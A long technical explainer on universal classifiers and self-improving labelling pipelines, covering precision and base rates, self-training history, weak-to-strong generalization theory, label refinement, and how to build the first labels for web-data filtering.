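# Training a Better Universal Classifier from a Weak One: Self-Improving Labelling Pipelines and How They Fail

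## What a universal classifier is and how it can train its successor

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or web pages into mathematics and everything else. Most classifiers use one fixed set of categories. Their developers collect thousands of examples, pay people to label them, and train a model to reproduce the labels. If the definition of a category changes, the developers need new labels and have to retrain the model. A universal classifier is a model that judges whether an item fits any category described to it in words, without retraining. It takes both the item and the description as input, so a user can add a category by writing a sentence or a page that describes it.

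Because of that flexibility, a universal classifier is often less accurate on any one category than a dedicated classifier trained on plenty of good labels. But it can label a very large collection of items at little cost. Developers can then train a new classifier on those labels and use it to label everything again. Whether the new classifier improves on the old one, and for how many rounds, depends mostly on the kind of mistakes in the labels.

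### Two ways to build one

The simplest universal classifier is a large language model prompted with a definition and an item and asked whether the item fits the definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models specialised for this task. A developer supplies a content policy and a piece of content, and the model returns a verdict with its reasoning. A traditional safety classifier, in OpenAI's description, "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rule from labelled examples. The prompted models still depend on earlier human labels, because OpenAI trained the internal tool behind them by rewarding agreement with human experts on policy-labelling tasks. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the prompted models, which are too slow and expensive to run on all the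 content on a large platform.

The other common form is much smaller and uses textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another. The model is trained on large datasets of sentence pairs, each marked as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and learns to score new pairs. To use it as a universal classifier, the user supplies the item as the first text and a sentence stating the category as the second. Given "The central bank raised its main rate by a quarter point" and "This text is about monetary policy", the model should return a high entailment score. The user can change the category by changing the second sentence, or choose among twenty topics by pairing the item with twenty such sentences and taking the one with the highest score. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026), a benchmark for classifiers of this kind, traces the method to Yin and colleagues (2019). Typical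 entailment models have around 300 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while a useful prompted model has several billion.

### Precision, recall and rare categories

Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the classifier flags. A classifier can raise precision but lower recall by flagging almost nothing, or do the reverse by flagging almost everything. People therefore often report F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is low if either is low. The base rate is the share of all items that belong to the category, and newcomers tend to greatly underestimate its importance.

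Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents, or 1%, belong to the category. A classifier with 90% recall finds 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, that adds 495 false positives. Only 90 of the 585 flagged documents are then correct, so precision is about 15% and F1 is 0.26. Overall accuracy is still 95%, although a program that rejected every document would score 99%.

In general, with recall r, false alarm rate f and base rate b:

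precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

At a base rate of 20%, the same classifier would have a precision of 82%. A precision figure from a test set where a fifth of the items belong is therefore close to useless for predicting precision on the open web. Real base rates can be even lower than the example's 1%. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes a labelled web corpus from the company Essential AI, puts mathematics at under 0.5% of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. At 0.5%, precision in the example would fall to about 8%.

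A second check can raise precision if its errors are independent of the first's. If a second classifier with the same recall and false alarm rate but independent errors checks the 585 flagged documents, it keeps 81 of the 90 good ones and about 25 of the 495 bad ones, and precision rises to 77%. If the same deterministic classifier runs twice, it flags the same 585 documents and precision stays the same. The difference lies in the kind of error. Random errors follow no pattern and tend to average out over many labels, whereas systematic errors recur on a recognisable kind of item, as when a classifier for mathematics flags every page with a table of football results. A model trained on those labels can learn to treat football tables as mathematics.

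Cheap universal classifiers are far from perfect. Aarab tested 38 models on 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, without training them on the tasks. The measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare classes count as much as common ones. The best entailment model averaged 0.60 and the best prompted language model 0.67. The top average, 0.72, went to a reranker, a type of model that search engines use to score how well a document matches a query. The reranker did much better on sentiment (0.92) than on emotion (0.49).

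Size helps some designs more than others. The prompted models' macro F1 rose from 0.28 at 270 million parameters to 0.67 at 12 billion, while large entailment models beat their smaller versions by only 3.5 points on average. Aarab excluded models above 12 billion parameters because the benchmark concerns fast, cheap deployment. The scores therefore cover models that someone might afford to run over a large corpus, but not today's strongest models, which are far above that size limit.

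### The loop

The teacher is the model that produces the labels, and the student is the model trained on them. A weak label is a label from an imperfect source, such as an earlier classifier, that developers train on as if it were true.

1. Define. Write down the category, including what to do with borderline cases. People then label a small anchor set, a collection of items with trusted labels that stays out of training and serves to measure each generation.
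2. Label. Run the teacher over a large pool of unlabelled items and store its verdicts and scores.
3. Select. Choose which weak labels to train on, for example those with the most confident scores, and set the others aside.
4. Train. Fit the student to the selected labels.
5. Test. Compare student and teacher on the anchor set, and promote the student only if it does better.
6. Relabel. Let the promoted student label the whole pool again, including the items set aside at step 3, and return to step 3.

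One full round of labelling, selecting and training is called a generation. If the teacher is the student itself or an earlier version of it, the procedure is self-training. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger student, such as a larger model with broader pretraining, becomes more accurate than the weaker teacher that labelled its data. This is possible because training can average out the teacher's random errors. Systematic errors, however, tend to pass to the student and may grow from one generation to the next.

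A student trained on labels for a single category becomes a classifier for that category only, even if its teacher was universal. To train a better universal classifier, the developers need weak labels for many different descriptions, so that the student keeps learning to use the description as well as the item.

A student can also be worth training when it is less accurate than its teacher. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI prompted a 32-billion-parameter model to tag web documents by subject, page type, complexity and quality, then trained a model of half a billion parameters on the tags. The student was slightly worse, scoring within 3% of its teacher on a measure of agreement between annotators, but it was fast enough to tag 23.6 billion documents in about 90,000 GPU-hours.

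A universal classifier's verdicts have three main uses, and errors do different damage in each. When the verdicts are used as labels to train a better classifier, a wrong label pushes it towards an error, though other labels may outweigh this. When they are used to filter a training corpus, by deciding which items stay in it, a false rejection removes a document from the training data entirely. The third use is scoring another model's outputs. OpenAI runs its internal classifier on generated images and video to block unsafe results as they appear, and in some launches such checking has taken up to 16% of total computing power. Errors in the scores matter more when developers also use them for training, because training then favours any output that the classifier wrongly scores highly.

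### Why the raw data has to stay

Step 6 works only if the rejected items still exist. Storage costs money, but if a filter deletes the items it rejects, its errors become permanent.

Yandex's developers measured how many useful pages an earlier round of filtering had removed (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). They searched the web for pages that helped answer factual benchmark questions, confirmed by training experiments that such pages improved a model's scores, and then looked for those pages in their own corpus. Only 35% were in the final version. Another 41% had never entered the raw corpus, and the filters had removed the remaining 24%.

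The developers then had a large language model label several hundred thousand documents and trained two new classifiers on the labels, one with 0.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The two had similar classification scores but ranked documents quite differently. The most consistent gains came from adding documents that the larger classifier had scored above 0.8. The smaller one had been rejecting valuable data, which was not visible in its classification score.

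Documents that scored poorly under one definition of quality can also turn out to be useful under a later one. *Unlocking Latent Value* (Varshney, Lokegaonkar et al., 2026) used an Amazon web corpus that an ensemble of classifiers had already sorted into 200 buckets by a single quality score. Conventional production mixes draw mainly on the top bucket. The paper relabelled documents along other dimensions, such as reasoning depth and how quickly the content goes out of date, and filtered the lower buckets by combinations of these. Models trained on filtered data from the tier just below the top beat those trained on the unfiltered top bucket by 6.7% on reasoning benchmarks and 13.7% on coding. After filtering, even data from a tier that standard pipelines often discard entirely gave better coding results than the top bucket. Strict filters favoured coding and numerical reasoning, while broader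 ones better preserved factual knowledge, so a team that has kept all its data can filter it differently for each purpose.

Old labels are also worth keeping. Humans can review the items on which two generations disagree, and developers can return to the previous labels if a generation proves worse than the anchor set suggested. This requires a record of which model produced each label and which wording of the category it used. Essential AI stores its tags beside each document, so researchers can make a new subset with a database query. It estimates that a researcher can write the query in under 15 minutes, whereas training a dedicated classifier takes weeks or months. The general advice predates all of these corpora. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a proposed questionnaire for data publishers, asks whether they saved the raw data as well as the labelled version "to support unanticipated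 future uses", and whether the labelling software is available.

### Early versions of the loop

Training a machine on its own outputs goes back at least to the 1960s. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyses a device that learns to detect an unknown fixed pattern. The device converges to the best possible detector when a teacher supplies the correct answers. If its own outputs replace the teacher's answers, it does not converge to that optimum, but Scudder found that it performs almost as well in any practical case.

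Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) applied the idea to words with two meanings. One example used 7,538 occurrences of "plant". The program first labelled an occurrence as a living plant if "life" appeared nearby and as a factory if "manufacturing" did. That covered 188 occurrences and left 98% unlabelled. A classifier trained on the 188 learned further clues, such as "animal" and "equipment". The program used it to label the rest, added the labels above a confidence threshold to the training set, and repeated the process. If confidence in a label later dropped below the threshold, the occurrence went back to the unlabelled pool. The program could therefore undo early mistakes, although Yarowsky warned that some strong but misleading clues became entrenched.

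Accuracy averaged 90.6% across twelve words when the classifier started from two seed words for each. It rose to 96.5% with better starting clues and the assumption that a word usually keeps one meaning within a document. The same kind of classifier, trained on hand labels without that assumption, reached 96.1%. The starting labels could make a large difference. For "sake" (benefit or drink), two seed words gave 59.6%, worse than always guessing the more common meaning, while clues from a dictionary definition gave 95.8%.

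Both of these systems had only one distinction to learn. In 1999 McCallum and Nigam, in *Text Classification by Bootstrapping with Keywords, EM and Shrinkage*, set out to sort an archive of 30,682 computer science papers into 70 topics. They spent about 90 minutes choosing a few keywords for each topic, and the program assigned each paper to the topic of the first keyword that matched. This labelled 12,657 papers and left 18,025 unlabelled. On a test set of 400 papers that experts had labelled by hand, keyword matching chose the right topic for 45%. Most of the errors were papers that contained no keyword, which made up 43% of the test set and counted as wrong. Among the papers that did contain a keyword, nearly four in five were labelled correctly.

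A simple word-count classifier trained once on the keyword labels was 47% accurate, hardly better than the keywords. McCallum and Nigam then used it to relabel every paper with a probability for each topic, trained a new classifier on those probabilities, and repeated the process until the results settled. For topics with few papers, they also drew on word statistics from the broader topics above them. Accuracy rose to 66%. Two human experts agreed with each other on 72% of the test papers, so there was little room for further improvement.

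The 18,025 unlabelled papers explain little of the gain, since the same procedure still reached 63% without them. McCallum and Nigam suspected that many of these papers fit none of the 70 topics. About a third of the papers in their original random sample fit none, and they had dropped those from the test set. Papers that fit no topic stayed in the training pool, however, and the procedure had to assign them to one of the 70 topics in each round.

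## When a student can be more accurate than its labels

McCallum and Nigam's final classifier was much more accurate than the keyword matching it started from. In 2023, OpenAI researchers saw a similar effect in much larger models, when GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model became more accurate than that model. Training rewards a student for agreeing with its labels, including the wrong ones, so these results are surprising at first. Whether agreeing with the labels also makes the student more accurate depends on the kind of errors in them and on what the student can learn.

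### Random errors

Take yes-or-no labels, and suppose that each has the same probability h of being flipped, whatever the item. A student with true error e can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the student is right and the label is wrong, which happens on h(1 − e) of the items, or the student is wrong and the label is right, which happens on (1 − h)e. The sum is

disagreement = h + (1 − 2h)e

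With h = 0.3, a perfect student disagrees with 30% of the labels, a student with 5% error disagrees with 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%, and a student with 10% error disagrees with 34%. As long as h is below one half, disagreement rises with true error, so the student that agrees most often with the noisy labels is also the most accurate.

The noise still slows learning. At h = 0.3, a difference of five points in true error shows up as only two points of disagreement, and a developer needs about six times as many labels to detect it. That is often practical when a classifier produces the labels. The formula applies only to disagreement on new items. A large network can memorise its training labels, including the flipped ones, which brings its disagreement with them to zero.

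Real classifiers rarely make both kinds of mistake equally often. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, proved that unequal flip rates do no fundamental harm if the rate for members of the category and the rate for non-members add up to less than 1. This means only that the classifier must flag members more often than non-members. The example classifier, with 90% recall and 5% false alarms, meets this condition easily, even though only 15% of its flags were correct at a base rate of 1%. If its errors were random, the 495 wrong flags would be spread across all kinds of non-members, and correct labels would outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1 within each kind.

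If recall is below one half, most members are labelled "no", and a student that follows the majority will reject them. Blum and Mitchell fix this by flipping more labels at random until both error rates are equal. The shared rate is then below one half, so the formula applies again.

### Systematic errors

If a teacher always gives the same verdict on the same item, its probability of mislabelling that item is either 0 or 1, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Suppose the teacher labels every page with a football table as mathematics, these pages make up 30% of the collection, and its other labels are correct. A perfect student would disagree with 30% of the labels, while a student that had learned the teacher's mistake would disagree with none. Minimising disagreement therefore leads the student to copy the mistake,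 and training on more labels from the same teacher makes it do so more exactly.

Lang and colleagues describe a crude rule that labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that works with word counts can give those two words large weights and every other word a weight of zero. It then reproduces all of the rule's labels, including the mistakes, and has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. A student can be more accurate than such a teacher only if something stops it from copying the teacher's labels.

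### Two views of the same item

Blum and Mitchell trained the student on different information from what the teacher uses. They wanted to find the home pages of university courses, using the words on each page and the words in links to it from other pages. Suppose the teacher labels a page "yes" if it contains the word "handouts". A student that uses only the link text cannot copy this rule, because its input does not include the words on the page.

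Their theorem makes four assumptions:

- Either view is enough to classify every page correctly.
- Within each class the two views are independent. Course pages with the word "handouts" attract the same link texts as course pages without it.
- The starting rule is weakly useful. It flags a non-negligible share of pages, and these belong to the category noticeably more often than pages in general.
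- The student's task is one that an algorithm could learn from labels with random flips.

The student can then reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled pages and the starting rule. The proof relies on the rule's systematic errors being random with respect to the link texts. The rule misses every course page that lacks the word "handouts", but under the independence assumption the link texts don't indicate which course pages those are.

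The rule can be very poor. Suppose 22% of pages are course pages, the word "handouts" appears on 5% of all pages, and 60% of those are course pages. The rule then finds only 14% of the course pages and wrongly flags 2.6% of the others, so the flip rates are 86% and 2.6%. They add up to about 89%, so the theorem still applies.

Blum and Mitchell tested the idea on 1,051 web pages from four universities. They started with 12 labelled pages and trained one classifier on page text and another on link text. Over 30 rounds, each classifier added the labels it was most confident about to a shared training set. The combined classifier's error fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page-text classifier's error fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link-text classifier's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%. The result is encouraging but supports the theorem only indirectly, because the proof needs one pass rather than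 30 rounds and the experiment started from labelled examples.

The independence assumption is very strong, and Blum and Mitchell themselves doubted it. If it held, unlabelled pages and a slight hint would be enough to work out the whole classification. In practice, the two views usually share some clues. Links to a page of football results tend to mention football, so a student trained on link texts can still learn the teacher's football mistake.

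### When correct labels spread to similar items

A weaker condition, called expansion, is enough if the student treats similar items alike. Expansion means that wrongly labelled items have many correctly labelled neighbours, which are slightly altered versions of an item, such as paraphrases of a text. If the student gives neighbours the same verdict, it can copy a wrong label only by getting the correctly labelled neighbours wrong too. That raises its disagreement with the labels, so training discourages it. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) used expansion to analyse self-training, and Lang and colleagues adapted it to a student with a weaker teacher.

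Expansion helps with isolated mistakes, such as a history essay that the teacher labelled as mathematics because of one odd phrase. Most paraphrases of the essay would lack the phrase and have the right label. Expansion does not help with the football tables, because their neighbours are other football tables with the same wrong label.

Lang and colleagues measure expansion by a number c, separately for each class. Take the correctly labelled items that the student also gets right, and suppose they make up a share s of all correctly labelled items. Their neighbours must then include more than c × s of the wrongly labelled items. If a share α of the labels is wrong, and the student always gives neighbours the same verdict, then under some further conditions

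student's true error ≤ disagreement with labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

With c = 0 this is the trivial bound, in which the two kinds of error add up. For a student that disagrees with a share α of the labels, as a perfect student would, the bound drops below the teacher's error once c exceeds two thirds. Wei and colleagues required nearly every item to get the same verdict as all its neighbours. Lang and colleagues showed that agreement with most neighbours is enough under a somewhat stricter version of expansion.

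They tested this on IMDb film reviews with the "incredible" and "horrible" rule as the teacher. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. Language models wrote the paraphrases. Each error rate given for the student is the highest from five runs.

| True class of review | Wrong labels from the rule | Measured c | Student's error where the rule gave a label | Student's error where it gave none |
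|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 35% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made slightly more on positive ones, as the measured values of c would suggest. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. However, this is a single small task, and c is hard to measure. Identifying the wrong labels requires true labels, and checking every possible set of items exactly is computationally intractable. Lang and colleagues used a randomised search, which may miss the worst case.

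### Errors the student cannot represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out how large the improvement should be. They studied models that predict a number, such as the solubility of a molecule, and measured error as the average squared difference from the truth. The student is a pretrained network whose internal representation of the data stays fixed while its last layer is trained.

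The argument is geometric. Think of all the functions the student can produce as a flat plane, with the truth as a point on it. The teacher is a point above the plane, because some of its errors are of a kind the student cannot produce. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the plane, directly below the teacher. The student, the teacher and the truth now form a right-angled triangle, so by Pythagoras' theorem

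student error = teacher error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the teacher. If the teacher's error is 5, and 4 of it lies off the plane, the student's error is 1. The equation is exact when the student's functions form a flat space like this one. For any convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members, the gain is at least as large as the misfit. The result also assumes that the student can represent the truth and finds the best possible fit to the teacher.

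Misfit is attractive because it can be measured without true labels. In experiments on three datasets of molecular properties, with a 12-layer student and much smaller teachers, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy closely matched the misfit. But when they swapped the roles of teacher and student on synthetic data, the misfit matched the accuracy lost. The same happened without a swap when pretraining data was scarce, because the 8-layer student then had a worse representation than its 2-layer teacher. A larger student is therefore not necessarily stronger than its teacher, and a developer who knows only the misfit cannot tell whether accuracy rose or fell.

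Classifiers usually train with a different measure of error, cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, again for convex sets of students. When the students do not form a convex set, it gives a similar result for weighted combinations of several student models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

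### Limits on copying that come from training

A student that could represent all of its teacher's errors may still not learn them. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied artificial data modelled on images, with signals that were easy or hard to learn. In a picture of a dog, the face might be the easy signal and the tail the hard one. Their teacher could use only easy signals, so it did no better than chance on items with only hard ones. But some items had both, and the teacher could label these correctly from the easy signal, which let the student learn the hard signal from those labels.

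With plenty of data, the student reached almost zero test error while still disagreeing with a noticeable share of the labels. When Oh and colleagues kept training until the student fitted every label, its test error rose back to about the teacher's level. A developer who looks only at agreement with the weak labels would choose the later, worse version. With scarce data, fitting every label could be harmless or harmful, depending on the number of items.

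The size of the training set can limit how closely a student copies its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, trained until it stops changing. Training on m items can change the student only within an m-dimensional part of the space of possible models, so it cannot reproduce the teacher exactly.

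The gain can be large in favourable cases. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simple two-layer networks in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* and found that, for one very regular kind of target, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error quarters the student's. They found smaller gains or none for other targets and stopping times.

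*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), an analysis of linear models, finds that a student can filter out a teacher's noise but cannot make up for the teacher's inability to represent part of the truth. A student that fits such a teacher's labels has to discard information it could otherwise have learned.

### Why boosting is different

Boosting is an older method that also makes a strong classifier from weak ones, but it needs true labels in every round. Bradley and Schapire's *FilterBoost* describes a version for very large datasets. In each round, the algorithm draws new, correctly labelled examples, favouring those the current classifier gets wrong. It trains a weak classifier on them and adds it to a weighted vote with the earlier ones. The weak classifiers only have to do better than chance on the examples they receive. If each is right 60% of the time, the basic bound guarantees that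 the combined error falls below 5% within about 1,400 rounds.

Boosting uses true labels to find the items it still gets wrong. If a teacher's labels replaced them, boosting would treat every item on which the student corrected the teacher as a mistake. It would give those items more weight, pushing the student to copy the errors it had avoided.

### Equally accurate teachers, different students

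The misfit result assumes that the student could represent the truth if it had perfect labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop that assumption. Their student also has a fixed representation and finds the best fit to its labels, with error again measured as an average square. They show that

student error = A + transmitted teacher error

A is the error that the representation would leave even with perfect labels. The transmitted part is the teacher error that the student can represent and therefore copies. The student filters out the rest of the teacher's error, so it is more accurate than its teacher only if the filtered part is larger than A. When A is zero, this reduces to Charikar and colleagues' equation.

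In Li and Cai's example, A is 2 and the teachers' average error is 5, made up of a component of size 4 and a component of size 1. A student that copies only the smaller component has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, which is better than the teachers'. A student that copies only the larger one has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is worse, even though the teachers are equally accurate in both cases.

Picking the most accurate teacher or weighting several teachers by their accuracy can therefore be a mistake. The second method may give almost no weight to a teacher whose large errors the student would have filtered out. In a simulation, the correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors pointed in all directions equally and 0.34 when they had more structure. Li and Cai used only synthetic data and leave open how often this happens in practice. The exact formula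 also does not cover a network whose internal representation changes during training.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Li and Cai use two imaginary worlds to prove that a developer cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether to train a student or keep the teacher. In both worlds, every item has three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's representation contains u and z but not v. The first teacher outputs 2u + z + v, so a student trained on its outputs learns 2u + z. The correct output is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

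| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Better choice | Keep the teacher | Train the student |

The items, the teacher's outputs and the student's outputs are the same in both worlds. The misfit is also 1 in both, but the student is worse than its teacher by 1 in the first world and better by 3 in the second. A second teacher, which outputs −2u + z − v, does not help, because the right decisions for that teacher are reversed and the best way to combine the two teachers also depends on which world is real. Without any true labels, every decision procedure has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the worlds.

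Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ but cannot reveal an error they all share. Knowing exactly how the teachers were trained, or assuming that their errors are suitably unrelated, can provide some of the missing information. But unlabelled data cannot confirm that such assumptions hold.

A little clean data can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. In the example, the true value for any item is nonzero and has opposite signs in the two worlds, so one correct label shows which world is the real one. Real problems need more labels because the labels are noisy and there are more possibilities to distinguish.

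### Refining the labels before training

A developer could also try to improve the labels before training on them. In label refinement, the strong model receives some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, writes new labels, and then trains on those. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) proved in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under their assumptions, both this method and direct training on the weak labels leave an error that no amount of additional data removes.

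Under the assumptions, a language model is a mixture of hidden concepts, which might be personas. The untrained strong model and the ideal trained one behave identically within each concept and differ only in how often they use each concept. The weak labeller is biased within each concept, and the strong model is not given the exact bias. The mathematical form of each concept's outputs is known.

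Training the strong model directly on the weak labels combines the biases of its original behaviour with those of the labels. In refinement, the strong model has to infer the right concept from biased examples, and it generally assigns some probability to the wrong ones. The resulting error can be very small if the concepts look very different in the weak labels, but it can be large if the labeller's bias makes the right concept hard to recognise.

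Somerstep and colleagues also built a method that converges to the right answer. It estimates the concepts separately in the strong model's outputs and in the weak labels, then matches the two sets. It takes the proportions from the weak labels and the behaviour from the strong model. This works only if the data determines the concepts uniquely and the matching succeeds, and they call the method idealised. In a small experiment, they tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona using labels from weaker models. Direct training reduced its accuracy, while refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona. A simplified version of their method did well on both accuracy and persona.

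These negative results are compatible with the earlier positive ones, which guarantee a student better than its teacher but not one that is eventually right about everything. In Li and Cai's formula, too, the transmitted error remains no matter how many items the teacher labels. The proofs also assume that the strong model already has the right behaviour among its concepts, so they do not cover a student that must learn an entirely new one.

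## Making the first set of labels

Many of the systematic errors a student copies from its teacher come from choices developers make before the teacher labels anything, starting with how they word the category.

### Writing the definition

Two projects looked for "educational" web pages but meant different things by the word. Kong, Gunter and Pang (2024), in *Large Language Model-guided Document Selection*, asked a language model whether each page would be educational and engaging for a college student. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built its FineWeb-Edu corpus to collect pages suitable for teaching schoolchildren (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). A page about quantum field theory could pass the first test and fail the second.

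Hugging Face chose the lower level to stop the labelling model from favouring highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. The company warns in the notes to its *FineWeb-Edu classifier* that the classifier may do worse on material for higher education. Other projects have inherited this choice. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses the prompt for other languages and adds only information about the language.

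A definition also has to settle borderline cases. Under Hugging Face's prompt, a page full of advertisements can earn one point out of five if it has some basic information on an educational topic. A page that is too advanced for grade school can earn three points but not the fourth. A simple way to find the cases a draft misses is to have two people apply it to the same hundred items. Where they disagree, either the definition needs another sentence or the category is too vague for any labeller to get right.

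Developers can base their first labels on existing standards or have a language model propose them. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project to train language models only on material for young children, took its definitions from American school standards and then used software to search for better prompt wordings. For *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a language model invented 547 labels for low-quality text, which the researchers merged into nine groups. That project labels individual lines because a good article often shares a page with a cookie notice. Some researchers label individual tokens, using features that a tool called a sparse autoencoder finds inside a model.

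### Yes or no, a score, or several attributes

Kong and colleagues asked the teacher for "yes" or "no" labels. Hugging Face tried several formats and got the best results from an additive scale, on which the model checks one criterion at a time and adds up the points. Both formats let developers move the threshold later without relabelling, because a student trained on yes-or-no labels can output a probability. But that probability measures how likely the teacher is to label the page "yes", so a page that clearly meets the definition, but only just, can get a probability near 1.

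A student model may not learn fine distinctions between the scores in its training labels. In Hugging Face's test set of 46,867 pages, the large model gave the top score to 125, and the student gave it to only one of those.

A single score also doesn't show why a page scored low. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had a large model score 500,000 German pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, and trained one student model for each criterion.

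### Finding examples of a rare category

About 9% of the pages in Hugging Face's test set scored at least 3, so a random sample contained plenty of educational pages. A random sample of 460,000 pages would contain about 2,300 members of a category with a base rate of 0.5%, but only about five members of a category with a base rate of one in 100,000.

A poor classifier can help find members to label. At a base rate of 1%, the 585 documents that the example classifier flagged included 90 members, while a random set of 585 would include about six. Sending the flagged documents to a better labeller therefore yields far more labelled members for the same money. But the flagged documents leave out the members that the classifier missed, so the sample should also include some documents chosen at random.

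Positive examples can also come from collections already known to be good. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec et al., 2026) used 100,000 positive documents per language from sources such as exam questions, chat datasets and Wikipedia-based text, repeating documents where a language had too few. The negatives were random web pages. This method needs no labelling model, but the classifier may learn the formatting of the collections, and Turki and colleagues could not rule this out. In a second version, they took the negatives from pages that a preliminary classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. These pages were typically fluent but not very useful, and using them as negatives improved results in French and Spanish.

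An enriched sample no longer has the real base rate, which distorts the student's scores. Suppose half the training items belong to the category. If the scores are accurate probabilities for that sample, and its members and non-members resemble those in the corpus, then with a real base rate b

real odds = score / (1 − score) × b / (1 − b)

At a base rate of 0.5%, a page with a score of 0.9 has only about a 4% chance of belonging.

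### Prompting a language model

The first labels now usually come from a prompted language model, but models differ a lot in how well they label. Kong and colleagues had three sizes of Llama 2 label the same documents, trained a student on each set of labels, and used each student to filter a web corpus. They then trained a one-billion-parameter language model on each filtered corpus.

| Labelling model | Average benchmark score |
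|---|---|
| None (unfiltered corpus) | 48.6 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 48.1 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 50.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 51.4 |

The smallest model had answered "yes" for about 98% of the documents, so its labels were nearly useless. Showing it five examples labelled by the largest model raised the score only to 48.8. The larger models were also less sensitive to wording. Across three versions of the prompt, results ranged from 49.9 to 50.9 with the 13-billion-parameter model and from 51.0 to 51.4 with the largest. Current small models are much better than Llama 2, but counting the "yes" answers is still an easy first check.

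Larger models are not always better labellers. For *Essential-Web v1.0*, Essential AI measured how well candidate labellers agreed with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Qwen2.5 scored 0.53 with 14 billion parameters, 0.74 with 32 billion and 0.70 with 72 billion. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.80 but was ten times slower than the 32-billion-parameter model on the company's hardware at the time. Models can make the same mistakes, so some human labels are still useful at this stage.

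*Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) used 100 texts to choose the model, the prompt and the prompt's language. People labelled 50 of them, and the other 50 were translated pages that kept their scores from the English classifier. A set this small can reveal a labeller that marks everything "yes", but it can't separate two good labellers, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 texts has a standard error of four points.

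### Keyword rules and data programming

Rules take almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why a rule flagged an item. They work best for surface traits of a text. To find rules for low-quality pages, Hugging Face compared a better and a worse version of the same web crawl on more than 50 simple statistics. It picked 16 cutoffs where the two differed, trained test models on the filtered data, and kept three rules. One discards a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together the three removed about 22% of the text and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

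Rules miss too much when labels depend on meaning, as topic labels do. McCallum and Nigam's keywords did not match 43% of their test papers. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) also object in *TBDFiltering* that hand-written rules apply only to specific cases and need constant manual tuning.

Data programming makes such rules more useful by combining many of them. Researchers at Stanford University introduced it in 2016 and built the Snorkel software around it. Experts write short programs that each vote "yes" or "no" on an item or abstain. A statistical model called the label model then estimates how accurate each program is without using any true labels.

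This is possible because accurate rules agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones. Take three rules that always vote, make independent errors, and are equally accurate on members and non-members. Let a be twice a rule's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. For any two rules, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their a values. Call these products m₁₂, m₁₃ and m₂₃. Then

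a₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

Suppose the first and second rules agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so a₁² = 0.64 and the first rule is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for the second and 70% for the third. The equations would also fit rules that are wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so the method has to assume that the rules mostly beat chance.

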